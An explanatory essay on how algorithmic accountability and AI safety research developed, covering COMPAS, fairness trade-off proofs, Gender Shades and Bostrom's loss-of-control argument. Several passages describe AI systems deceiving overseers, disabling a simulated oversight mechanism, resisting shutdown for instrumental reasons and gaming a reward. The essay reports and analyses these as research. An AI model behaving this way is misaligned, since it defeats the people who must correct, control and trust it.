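# How algorithmic accountability and AI safety diverged, and what each missed

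## What were the two movements, and what did each want to prevent?

Algorithmic accountability and AI safety are two research fields that study the dangers of artificial intelligence. Accountability researchers study the harm and unfairness that algorithms cause when courts, employers, police forces and welfare offices use them, and ask who must answer for it. AI safety researchers look for ways to keep increasingly capable AI systems from causing large-scale harm, above all by acting against the intentions of the people who build and run them. Both fields have older roots, but *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) dates their consolidation to the mid-2010s, when AI systems were coming into practical use.

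Both movements deal mostly with machine learning, a way of making software in which a program learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. This causes much of the trouble, because no programmer writes the rule that marks a particular defendant as dangerous or the goal that a future system turns out to pursue, so nobody can find either by reading the code.

### The defendant and the score

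American courts use programs that compare a defendant's record with those of earlier defendants and rate how likely the defendant is to commit another crime. A judge may see a high score and keep someone in jail until trial even though that person would have harmed nobody if released. ProPublica's investigation of one such program, COMPAS, drew wide attention to this problem.

Accountability researchers worry less about a single wrong score than about patterns in the mistakes, since every method of prediction makes some, including judges' hunches. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) puts unequal classification at the centre of fair machine learning, the technical wing of the field. A program might, for example, mark harmless people as dangerous more often in one racial group than in another. The field's main conference has a broader scope. Its description of itself, quoted in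 *ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency*, a notice from the Barcelona university UPF, also mentions systems that reduce accountability and hinder due process. By that standard, a program can harm a person even when its errors fall evenly across groups, if the person cannot find out why it rated them as it did and has nobody to challenge.

It is hard to say who should answer to him. A firm wrote the program, police departments supplied the arrest records, a county bought the licence and a judge signed the order, so each can point to the others. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this problem "many hands". She described three more barriers to accountability: developers excuse errors as unavoidable "bugs", people blame the computer as if it were a moral agent, and software firms own their products while refusing liability for them. *Accountability in an Algorithmic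 Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, finds that all four barriers are higher with machine learning.

Their remedy starts from the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability. An actor is accountable when it has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a regulator or an oversight committee, which can question it, judge it and perhaps punish it. Applying the definition means deciding who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. The accountable party may be a company officer or the public agency that bought the system, even if someone else made the mistake. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds the public as a third party, so that people can have the harm recognised and seek redress or changes to the system. Otherwise, a developer and a regulator could satisfy each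 other with paperwork while the man stayed in jail.

This way of thinking is sociotechnical, meaning that it treats a technology together with the people, firms and institutions around it. Computer scientists tend to abstract those surroundings away. Selbst and colleagues named the "traps" that result, and *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) summarises them. Engineers fall into the framing trap when they test the program for fairness but leave out the judge who reads its output. A county falls into the portability trap when it uses a score designed for parole to make bail decisions. A score can also have a ripple effect, changing the court that the engineers studied, because judges may hesitate to release anyone with a high score.

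### The system that resists correction

Safety researchers worry about a case that lies mostly in the future. A company trains a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) and has it run a long project with little supervision. During training, the model picked up a goal close to the one its makers intended, but not the same. When staff notice and try to correct it, the model sends false reports, hides what it is doing and blocks attempts to shut it down, because it can achieve almost any goal more easily if it is still running.

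This is called loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. A chatbot that invents a medical fact has malfunctioned, but this is not loss of control because people can still switch it off. The most extreme concern is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Experts disagree widely about how likely these outcomes are, and some consider them implausible.

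Alignment, the field's central concept, means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, or what is good for people. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, an essay by a safety researcher, distinguishes "intent alignment", which means behaving as someone intended, from "value alignment", which means acting in accordance with that person's values. A translation app needs only intent alignment, but an agent that acts on someone's behalf without waiting for instructions needs something closer to value alignment, which may be much harder to achieve. Both differ from competence, since a system can also fail because it doesn't know how to do the task.

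Alignment is also different from control. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that a system which robustly pursues its developers' objectives remains controllable, while a misaligned one might still be controllable if its safeguards are good enough. An accountability researcher would notice a gap here, since alignment with the people in charge does not help a defendant when a risk score does exactly what the vendor and the county intended and still wrongs him.

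Safety researchers place responsibility mainly on the developer, before anything goes wrong, whereas Bovens's forum meets afterwards. Uuk and colleagues warn that people may be unable to detect the worst losses of control, trace them to a source or recover from them, in which case no hearing would take place. The victims could be everyone, including people not yet born. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) connects this to a difference in values. It describes the safety agenda as mainly utilitarian, aiming to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, and the ethics agenda as giving priority to those who already carry most of society's burdens.

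### What each side accepts as evidence

Accountability researchers can examine a system in use by comparing its error rates across groups, reading the contract, and talking to the people it sorted. Safety researchers have had to rely on theory and laboratory experiments. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs"; the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. It is hard to say whether this was goal-directed deception or role-play in response to a heavily loaded prompt.

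Uuk and colleagues tried to grade this kind of evidence by reviewing 19 studies of eight properties that loss of control would involve, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. They asked whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, covered the whole property, and would carry over to real use. They graded the evidence "weakly plausible", which is not a probability. None of the studies did well on carrying over to real use. The grade is also dated, because it covers only models available up to mid-2025. Better evidence may be out of reach for the most dangerous abilities, because no responsible researcher would let a system escape to learn whether anyone could recapture it.

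The contrast shows up in published work. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences, published between 2020 and 2025. They also used the models to record the methods and evidence mentioned in each abstract from the two fields. A paper could count under several headings.

| What the papers draw on | Ethics (4,226 papers) | Safety (2,182 papers) |
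|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 68.5% | 93.8% |
| Studies of people | 10.5% | 1.1% |
| Data from participants | 9.8% | 1.1% |
| Audits | 4.9% | 0.4% |
| Systems already in use | 4.8% | 0.8% |
| Attacks on models | 3.5% | 21.4% |
| Inner workings of models | 2.2% | 37.6% |

Part of the gap is due to the subject of safety research, since nobody can audit a system that does not exist or interview the survivors of a disaster that has not happened. The count also leaves out the tests that most leading developers now run on their own new models. But many people already use the models that safety researchers study, and the researchers could study those people too. Among the ethics papers, more than two thirds rely on automated metrics and only about one in twenty draws on an audit, so the field works with affected communities less than its image suggests.

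Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17. Respondents across disciplines agreed that the field needs more evidence about how AI affects people. But technical researchers tended to value studies of people less, and they collaborated across disciplines less often. Some technical interviewees were unhappy with a culture that reduces harm to a single score. Most of the sample came through a conference that brings the two fields together, so it probably leans towards people who were already in contact with the other field.

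### Names that kept moving

The labels have changed enough to mislead anyone who compares old and new papers. On the accountability side, the term "algorithmic accountability" emphasised who must answer for algorithms, while "fairness, accountability and transparency" was shortened to FAT. The field's conference was called FAT* until its organisers renamed it FAccT immediately after the 2020 meeting, according to a historical note on ACM FAccT's *Sponsors and Supporters* page. "AI ethics" is now the usual umbrella term, but Bristow and colleagues find it misleading because concern for people in the distant future is also an ethical position.

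Safety researchers have changed their field's name more often. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist, coined "friendly AI" for a general AI that would benefit humanity. In 2014 the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the non-profit where Yudkowsky worked, both began to use the term "alignment". Contributors to the forum thread *when was the term ai alignment coined* trace the institute's use to a research agenda of that year. "AI safety" caught on around 2015. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, a founding research director at the British government's AI institute views that choice as a bid for legitimacy, because the phrase also covered respectable problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. It worked well enough that people with no special interest in extinction began to call themselves safety researchers, and those who were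 concerned with extinction popularised "existential safety" to distinguish themselves.

"Alignment" also changed meaning after GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. GPT-3 could already perform many tasks but did not reliably follow instructions, and the techniques that fixed this came from alignment research. Engineers then took the word to mean getting language models to do what people want. The first targets of that work included racial and gender bias, a central concern of accountability researchers. The same essayist reports that opponents later tied "safety" to "wokeness", and that some institutions rebranded their work as "AI security".

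The terms now overlap. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) notes that alignment sometimes counts as a third camp and sometimes as part of either ethics or safety. The boundaries between the terms can shift even between editions of the same publication. The International AI Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact in its 2025 edition, but Bengio and colleagues dropped all four in 2026 to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities.

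### Are there really two camps?

Bristow and colleagues call the division between the two movements a false binary and worry that people will grow into the stereotypes if everyone keeps repeating them. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can quantify intelligence, whether the concentration of power in AI companies is antidemocratic, whether openly available models are dangerous, and much else. Their answers may correlate with the two labels, but many people hold a combination of views that neither label describes. Computer security specialists and the open-source community do not fit neatly on either side.

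Other work supports them. Bo and colleagues abandoned a two-category split and sorted their respondents by method into four groups: 32 technical, 26 sociotechnical, 25 governance and 10 normative. *The Challenge of Value Alignment: from Fairer Algorithms to AI Safety* (2021) treats that whole range as one problem about technology and human values. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), Häggström says the two fields differ mostly in emphasis. Häggström, a mathematician, has tried to work in both but admits to having contributed mainly to safety.

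The two-camp picture therefore describes people poorly, though it describes their questions and expectations better. Bristow and colleagues themselves identify a basic disagreement. Safety researchers generally think that continued progress will eventually make it possible to build autonomous agents that nobody can control, whereas ethics researchers consider the chance negligible for the foreseeable future, if not zero. Someone can hold a view between those two, or work on both sets of problems, but their view on this question still greatly affects what they would study first and what they would leave to others.

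### What counts as a miss

It is fair to say a field missed something only if the thing mattered, evidence or warnings about it existed at the time, and the field did little work on it.

People can miss a danger that has not yet materialised, so warnings have to count alongside data. Nissenbaum had described the computer as a scapegoat by 1996, and Bengio and colleagues trace the worry about loss of control back to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, so neither concern was new in the mid-2010s. But a warning has to give researchers something to work on, and an argument whose steps they can check should count for more than a prediction without one.

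The amount of work a field has done on a topic is hard to judge because it depends on where one draws the field's borders. Silva and Oduro classify studies of social bias in language models as ethics unless the paper treats bias mainly as a frontier-safety problem. They acknowledge that this makes the claim that safety neglects race partly true by construction, and they add measures that do not depend on the classification. A field may also have studied a question closely and reached the wrong answer, which is a different failing from never having studied it.

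## How did algorithmic accountability research begin, and what did it establish?

### A workshop in Montreal

In December 2014 Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas ran a one-day workshop in Montreal called Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning. It took place alongside NIPS (now NeurIPS), a leading machine learning conference, and gave the lawyers, policy experts and programmers who worried about automated decisions their first regular meeting place. A few computer scientists had worked on the problem earlier. Toon Calders and Sicco Verwer, for example, published methods for "discrimination-free classification" in 2010.

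Early in 2014 President Obama ordered a 90-day review of "big data", the large-scale collection and analysis of information about people. That review prompted the organisers of *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*. On the event's NeurIPS page, they cite the review's warning that decisions based on such data could discriminate even when nobody intends it, and its call for more "technical expertise to stop discrimination". They approached the problem as computer scientists, asking which formal properties a fair program should have, how to build programs that people can interpret, and how to test an existing program against a policy. They expected some of these problems to "lend themselves to novel computational solutions", an expectation that critics inside the field later distrusted.

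The talks ranged more widely. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who had left an industry job in 2011 to study harmful models, described the day in a blog post, *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (mathbabe, 2014). Michael Tschantz presented an experiment he had run with Anupam Datta. They set up browsers with no history, posed as male or female users, and recorded the ads Google showed them. The "men" saw far more ads for coaching towards jobs paying over $200,000. It was hard to say who had caused this, since the advertisers might have decided that men would pay more for coaching.

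Sorelle Friedler explained that deleting race from a hiring program's data does not remove its influence, because a postcode can stand in for race. Her team proposed ranking people within their own group and then comparing only the ranks, an approach O'Neil recognised as affirmative action and approved of. Ed Felten and Josh Kroll proposed encrypted records that an agency could use to prove it had applied the same program to everyone. These records would reveal whether a court had bent the rules for some defendants, but not whether a consistently applied rule was unfair.

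The participants also discussed how to reach politicians. They decided that policymakers respond to stories about innocent people wronged by a system, and that the field should look for such stories.

Other people founded organisations with a broader remit than computer science. By the time of the workshop, danah boyd, a social scientist at Microsoft Research, had set up Data & Society, an independent research institute in New York. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, founded the Algorithmic Justice League in 2016 and combined research with art and campaigning. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker launched the AI Now Institute at New York University in 2017, a year after running a symposium with the White House. All three groups started by treating an algorithm as something an institution does to people, rather than by searching for formal properties.

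The workshop became annual, and related ones grew up around recommender systems and language processing. In February 2018 the organisers brought them together in a two-day conference at New York University's law school. ACM FAccT's press release from that January lists 17 peer-reviewed papers and gives an expected attendance of over 450. The conference was first called FAT\*. Benthall (2018), in *Critical reflections on FAT\* 2018*, explains that the asterisk, a wildcard character in programming, showed that the conference covered a wider range than the earlier workshops. One of the two best-paper prizes went to a case study of a program that helps staff on a child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania decide which calls to investigate. By then, most people who knew of the field had heard of it through a controversy over a risk score in Florida.

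### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, the kind of story that the Montreal participants had hoped to find. *Machine Bias* alleged that COMPAS, a risk score sold by the company Northpointe, was biased against black defendants.

As attorney general, Eric Holder had asked the US Sentencing Commission to study whether risk scores were biased, but it had not done so. Two researchers who reviewed 19 American risk instruments in 2013 found that most had been validated in only one or two studies, often by the people who had built the instrument. The one small precedent was a 2006 study in which Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army compared another score's error rates by race among 532 men in a work-release programme. He found that the score wrongly rated 42.7% of the black men as high risk, against 27.7% of the white men.

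ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* applied Whiteacre's method to far more people. Florida has strong open-records laws, so the journalists could ask the Broward County sheriff for the scores of all 18,610 people the county had rated in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and missed court dates. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the journalists treated any score above 4, which Northpointe labels "medium" or "high", as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

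For the final comparison, they used the 7,214 people they could follow for two years. The counts for black and white defendants were as follows.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| **False positive rate** | 45% | 23% |
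| **False negative rate** | 28% | 48% |
| **Higher scorers with a new arrest** | 63% | 59% |

The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest who had received a higher score. For black defendants it was 805 out of 1,795, nearly twice the rate for white defendants. The opposite error, a low score for someone who was later arrested again, was much more common among white defendants. Overall accuracy was similar for both groups, so anyone who checked only accuracy would have missed the difference.

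Northpointe replied that a score should mean the same thing for every defendant, and that COMPAS met this standard. ProPublica's own counts support the company's claim, as the last row of the table shows. Outside researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also sided with the company. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, they reanalysed the data and found that 29% of white and 35% of black defendants with low scores had a new arrest. The figures were 53% and 56% in the medium band, and 73% and 75% in the high band. They argued that these results met the usual standards of psychological testing for an unbiased test.

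Their other objections varied in strength. They objected that ProPublica had grouped medium scores with high ones, but ProPublica had also run the analysis with high scores alone, and the ratio between the false positive rates rose from about two to about three. They also pointed out that Northpointe had designed the reoffending scales for people on probation or parole, not for people awaiting trial. This is a serious criticism, but it applies to Broward County, which was using the score to decide whom to release before trial, at least as much as to the journalists who studied the county's practice.

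Flores and colleagues worried most that black defendants might end up worse off if a newspaper scandal drove courts back to intuition. They cite decades of research in which statistical tools predicted reoffending better than professionals' unaided judgement did.

### Why both sides could be right

ProPublica and Northpointe were measuring different things, and in Broward County no imperfect score could have satisfied both. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why with a short equation that links four numbers, each calculated separately for each group:

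- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group who go on to a new arrest.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a high-risk rating who go on to a new arrest. Northpointe wanted this to be equal across groups.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people with a new arrest whom the program had rated low risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people without a new arrest whom the program had rated high risk. ProPublica's headline finding concerned this number.

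The equation is:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

The false positive rate can be derived by counting people. In a group of *N*, *pN* people go on to a new arrest, and the program correctly flags *pN*(1−FNR) of them. These make up a share PPV of all its flags, so there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each correct one. Multiplying that ratio by the number of correct flags gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing the result by (1−*p*)*N*, the number of people with no new arrest, gives the rate.

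Suppose a program works equally well for two groups of 1,000 people, with a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.6 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.4 in each. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people are arrested again, and the program flags 300 of them. Since 60% of its flags are correct, it flags 500 people in total, 200 of them wrongly. Those 200 are among the 500 people who were not arrested again, so the false positive rate is 40%.

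In the second group the base rate is 0.3, so 300 people are arrested again. The program flags 300 people, 180 of them correctly and 120 wrongly. Since 700 people in this group are not arrested again, the false positive rate is about 17%. A person who will not be arrested again is more than twice as likely to be rated high-risk in the first group as in the second, although the program never used anyone's group and a flag is equally likely to be correct in both.

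In the Broward data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants were arrested again. Chouldechova concludes that when these rates differ, any score with equal predictive values must have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both. Making the false positive rates match while keeping predictive values equal would raise the share of rearrested black defendants the program misses from 28% to around 70%. A court could instead match the error rates by using a different cutoff for each group, but a high-risk rating would then no longer mean the same thing for everyone.

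Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, independently reached a more general version of this result. They considered three conditions. The first, calibration, requires that about 30% of the people in each group who receive a score of 30% go on to reoffend, and likewise for every other score. The second requires that people who will not reoffend receive the same average score in both groups, and the third requires the same for people who will. They proved that a score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Even nearly meeting all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The result applies however the scores are produced, so a panel of judges who wrote down probabilities would face the same conflict.

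Northpointe and ProPublica arguably disagreed because they answered different people's questions about the score. A judge starts with the score and wants to know how likely this person is to reoffend, which is the question Northpointe answered. ProPublica answered the question of a defendant who doesn't intend to commit another crime and wants to know how likely the program is to mistake him for someone who does. Both questions are reasonable, and there is no mathematical way to choose between them.

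### What the proofs left open

The proofs rule out equality on every measure at once, but they don't excuse the whole COMPAS disparity, because the size of the gap also depends on how well the program predicts. In the example above, raising the PPV to 0.9 and cutting the FNR to 0.1 would lower the false positive rates to 10% and about 4%, shrinking the gap from 23 percentage points to less than six. COMPAS was a mediocre predictor. When only one of two defendants was later arrested again, it ranked the pair correctly about 64% of the time, by ProPublica's calculation.

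The consequences of the gap also depend on how a court uses the score. Chouldechova imagines a rule that gives low scorers the minimum sentence and high scorers the maximum. Among people who will not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between the groups is the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two sentences. With ProPublica's rates and sentences a year apart, black defendants who will not reoffend would serve about two and a half months longer on average than white ones. If the court instead used high scores to offer drug treatment or help with housing, the same error rates would benefit black defendants more.

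A longer criminal record does not fully explain the difference either. Chouldechova compared defendants who were not arrested again, adjusting for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge. The odds of a higher score were still 1.72 times as great for black defendants as for white defendants, down from 2.6 times before the adjustment.

The most difficult problem is that everyone in this dispute measured new arrests, because nobody can observe new crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many people with a clean record after release may have offended without being caught. If police are quicker to arrest black people for the same conduct, some of the difference between the 51% and 39% rearrest rates reflects policing. The proofs treat the base rate as a given, and so does a program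 that learns from arrest records. Flores and colleagues write that different rearrest rates describe defendants and the justice system, not bias in the test. That may be literally true, but a judge who relies on the test still passes along any bias in policing.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that a processing mistake had kept too many people with new arrests in ProPublica's two-year dataset. Correcting it lowers the overall rate of new arrests from 45.1% to 36.2%. ProPublica's main finding still holds, because the false positive and false negative rates each cover a single outcome group and hardly change with the group's size. The predictive values do change. If the error rates stay the same, Chouldechova's equation implies that only about 52% of higher scorers had a new arrest, instead of 61%, so the mistake had made the score look more reliable than it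 was.

The episode produced a result that later designers of risk scores had to consider, and it showed that choosing a fairness measure involves deciding who should bear the harm from mistakes. It gave less guidance on how to make that decision. In *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, Chouldechova and Roth (2018) reported on a meeting of experts held two years after the story broke. They judged that the basic science of the subject was still in its infancy, despite a surge of interest.

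### Gender Shades

The other study that made the field well known, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), appeared at the 2018 conference and needed much less mathematics. It tested three commercial programs that label photographs of faces as male or female, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Timnit Gebru was working at Microsoft Research at the time.

Buolamwini and Gebru first had to build a test. The existing collections of faces consisted mostly of people with lighter skin, 79.6% in one released by the US government and 86.2% in another, so a program could do badly on people with darker skin and still score very well overall. They gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries to get a balance of skin types and because their parliaments had many women. A dermatologist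 determined each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale, which Buolamwini and Gebru then split into lighter and darker halves. They used skin type instead of race because racial categories differ between countries and cover a wide range of appearances.

They ran the programs in April and May 2017. The table gives the share of faces in each group that each program got wrong.

| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
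|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| All faces | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

The results in the bottom row were good enough for a company to advertise. Comparing results by gender alone or skin tone alone would have exposed part of the problem, but the worst of it appears only when the two are combined. Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the test and well over half of the errors for every program.

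Lower-quality photographs from some of the African parliaments might have explained this, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison on the South African portraits alone, which had consistent lighting and included many people of each skin type. The pattern held, and all of Microsoft's mistakes in that subset were on darker-skinned women. Errors would probably be higher on street photographs, because the people in the portraits faced the camera with neutral or smiling expressions. The study is also narrower than its reputation, because it tested how well software guesses someone's sex, not how well it recognises who they are. Police forces use facial recognition to identify people, and Buolamwini and Gebru left it to future work to find out whether the same gaps appear there.

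*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on the three original companies' software and on that of two companies the first study had not named, Amazon and Kairos. It found that all three original companies had released updated software within seven months of the first audit. Their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, and their overall error rates had fallen by 5.7 to 8.3 points. Amazon's program misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%.

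The two unnamed companies serve as a rough comparison group, and they make it more likely that publicity, not just general progress in the technology, caused the improvement. The comparison is small, with only three named companies and two unnamed ones. The named companies also knew which test they had failed and could have tuned their programs to similar portraits. Even so, few social science studies were followed within months by product changes at three large firms, and reporting results by group soon became part of model cards and audits.

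The companies fixed only the error rate. Greater accuracy does not help people who do not want a camera to classify their sex, and Buolamwini and Gebru noted that American police already subject black people to more facial recognition searches than others. They wrote that accountability should include ways for people to consent and obtain redress, but that their paper covered neither. People within the field increasingly asked why so much of its work also went no further than error rates.

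### From metrics to institutions

Some of the doubts came from people who had done the mathematics, such as Chouldechova, who noted in her paper that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. In 2018 Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum, whose "many hands" problem had helped shape the field, argued that the effort to remove bias from AI could divert attention from whether anyone should build a given system at all. In the same year AFOG, the Algorithmic Fairness and Opacity Group at Berkeley, held a workshop on remedies that included law, labour organising and direct action as well as better algorithms and interfaces. Selbst and colleagues described the engineers' "traps" in the same period.

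Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) read and classified all 224 papers from the FAccT conference's first four years, 2018 to 2021, in *Four Years of FAccT*. A paper could fall under more than one topic; 69% dealt with fairness, and 26% each with transparency and accountability. Most of the fairness papers looked at differences in outcomes between groups, as ProPublica had, and few examined whether the procedure itself was fair.

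Most of the papers on accountability proposed auditing tools or professional standards that a company could adopt for itself, and they included little on regulation or its enforcement. They therefore left out the essential part of accountability by Bovens's definition, a forum with the power to question and punish.

Much of the work also drew on a few old datasets. Of the 75 papers that used a ready-made dataset, 18.7% used census records on income, 17.3% used COMPAS and 10.7% used German credit records. Only 23 papers in the whole collection introduced new real-world data. ProPublica had built the COMPAS dataset by requesting records from one sheriff and matching them to court files by name. Researchers then tested their algorithms on it, often outside any court setting, and their results were subject to the same processing error and problems with arrest data. A method that narrows a gap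 in this dataset may therefore not help actual defendants in Broward County.

Laufer and colleagues also surveyed the field's members. They wrote to 918 authors, reviewers and organisers, and 60 replied, so the answers reflect the views of some committed people but do not show how common each view was. Respondents rated the development of algorithms highly as intellectual work but lower for its effect on the world. Several said that the field failed to work on the actual problems of affected communities, or that it kept improving technologies without asking where they were appropriate. Others worried that companies could use a narrow fairness test to justify a harmful product, and that researchers from large technology firms had too much influence over the conference. Google and Facebook had helped fund its first meeting. None of the 54 people who described their politics called themselves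 conservative or libertarian.

Over those four years, accountability became a more common subject each year. Papers from law, the social sciences and ethics also grew in number and became one of the conference's most prominent themes, largely because of the 2021 meeting. When asked which further values the conference should take up, members suggested care, solidarity, privacy, participation and safety. Laufer and colleagues classed about 17% of the papers as dealing with long-term impact, but the most common subject among these was trust and disinformation, rather than the loss of control that concerned the AI safety movement.

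Members disagreed about where the turn towards power and institutions should lead. One respondent described a split between people who accept incremental change as progress and people who think only revolutionary change is enough. Some engineers felt unwelcome at a conference their own discipline had started, and one complained that it had become a place for criticism where hardly anyone built things any more.

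## How did AI safety research begin, and what did it establish?

### A non-profit and a philosopher

AI safety research began at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Eliezer Yudkowsky and two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the small non-profit in 2000 to hasten the arrival of machines smarter than people. According to MIRI's own history, Yudkowsky realised within about three years that such a machine's values might not match human ones, and the institute moved most of its research to that problem. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described how someone might design a benevolent machine mind and how its psychology would probably differ from a person's.

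The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) thought regulating AI was unnecessary and expected any rules that Congress enforced to be unworkable. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, the AI researcher Bill Hibbard (2003) called the institute's neglect of politics a fundamental error.

The field's best-known example comes from *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2003 paper by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. He imagined a superintelligence, meaning an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field, whose programmers mistakenly give it the sole goal of making paperclips. It turns the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal. Bostrom wrote that the ethical problems of such a machine were "quite distinct" from those of existing automation, so anyone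 who agreed with him had little reason to study the software used by banks or courts.

Yet Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) begin *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* with a bank's program that rejects black mortgage applicants although it isn't given their race. An auditor might discover that it relies on whether applicants' addresses are in poor neighbourhoods, but if the program is a complicated neural network, the auditor may never find out why it rejects them. Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask for transparency, auditability and a person who will take responsibility. They also note that an official who can override the program has a career incentive not to, since he can blame the program for a bad decision but not for a bad override. They wrote this draft three years before the Montreal workshop, and it covers much of what the participants discussed there.

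Bostrom and Yudkowsky then turn from the bank example to general AI, whose safety they consider a different class of problem. They explain why with Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not predict its exact moves, because they would have had to play chess as well as it did, but they could predict that its moves would tend to win. Engineers who build a system for thousands of situations they have never imagined likewise can't approve each action in advance, so they have to check what the system is trying to achieve.

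### The argument, premise by premise

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, worked out much of the theory, and his book *Superintelligence* brought it to a wide audience in 2014. The argument that people could lose control of AI rests on four premises:

- A machine's intelligence does not determine its goals.
- Whatever its final goal, staying in operation and gaining resources will usually help it.
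- People find it hard to specify a goal that captures what they want.
- A capable enough machine could resist when they try to correct the mistake.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Some philosophers object that a very intelligent machine would discover moral truths and act on them. Bostrom replies that a strong enough desire could override such beliefs, and that a superb planner might lack whatever faculty people use to grasp moral facts. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that will fall on a Tuesday. Such a man may be irrational, but he can still plan extremely well.

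This reply succeeds partly because the thesis is modest. It concerns which minds are possible, not how likely engineers are to build a dangerous one. A critic can accept all of it and still expect people who choose what to train, and who test the result, to end up with a machine that has decent goals. The thesis rules out only the assumption that intelligence would produce such goals by itself.

The argument depends more on the premise about self-preservation and resources. Bostrom, who credits the AI researcher Steve Omohundro with the underlying idea, calls it instrumental convergence. An agent whose goal extends into the future is more likely to achieve it if the agent is still running, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it places no value on its own survival. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, because it would then stop pursuing its present one. Bostrom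 allows exceptions. For example, an agent might rewrite its own goals so that others can trust it as a partner, or to free the storage taken up by a part it will hardly ever use.

Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador attacked this premise in a 2019 article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They argued that evolution gave people drives for survival and dominance, and that engineers need not build these into a machine. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, replied that a machine doesn't need such a drive to resist being switched off. Suppose a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, and it can prevent a person from switching it off. If a person might do so, preventing it raises the robot's expected reward, so a program that searches for the best plan will include that step. LeCun answered that competent engineers would add a term to the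 objective to rule out such behaviour. By then the two mostly disagreed about whether engineers would find each flaw in time to fix it.

One problem for AI safety is that goals are hard to specify. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. Its designers should have rewarded a clean floor. That mistake is easy to fix, but nobody knows how to write down a goal for a machine that acts across many areas of life. Even the whole body of law would not be enough, because legislators write laws for people who already share most of their values and will interpret the text sensibly.

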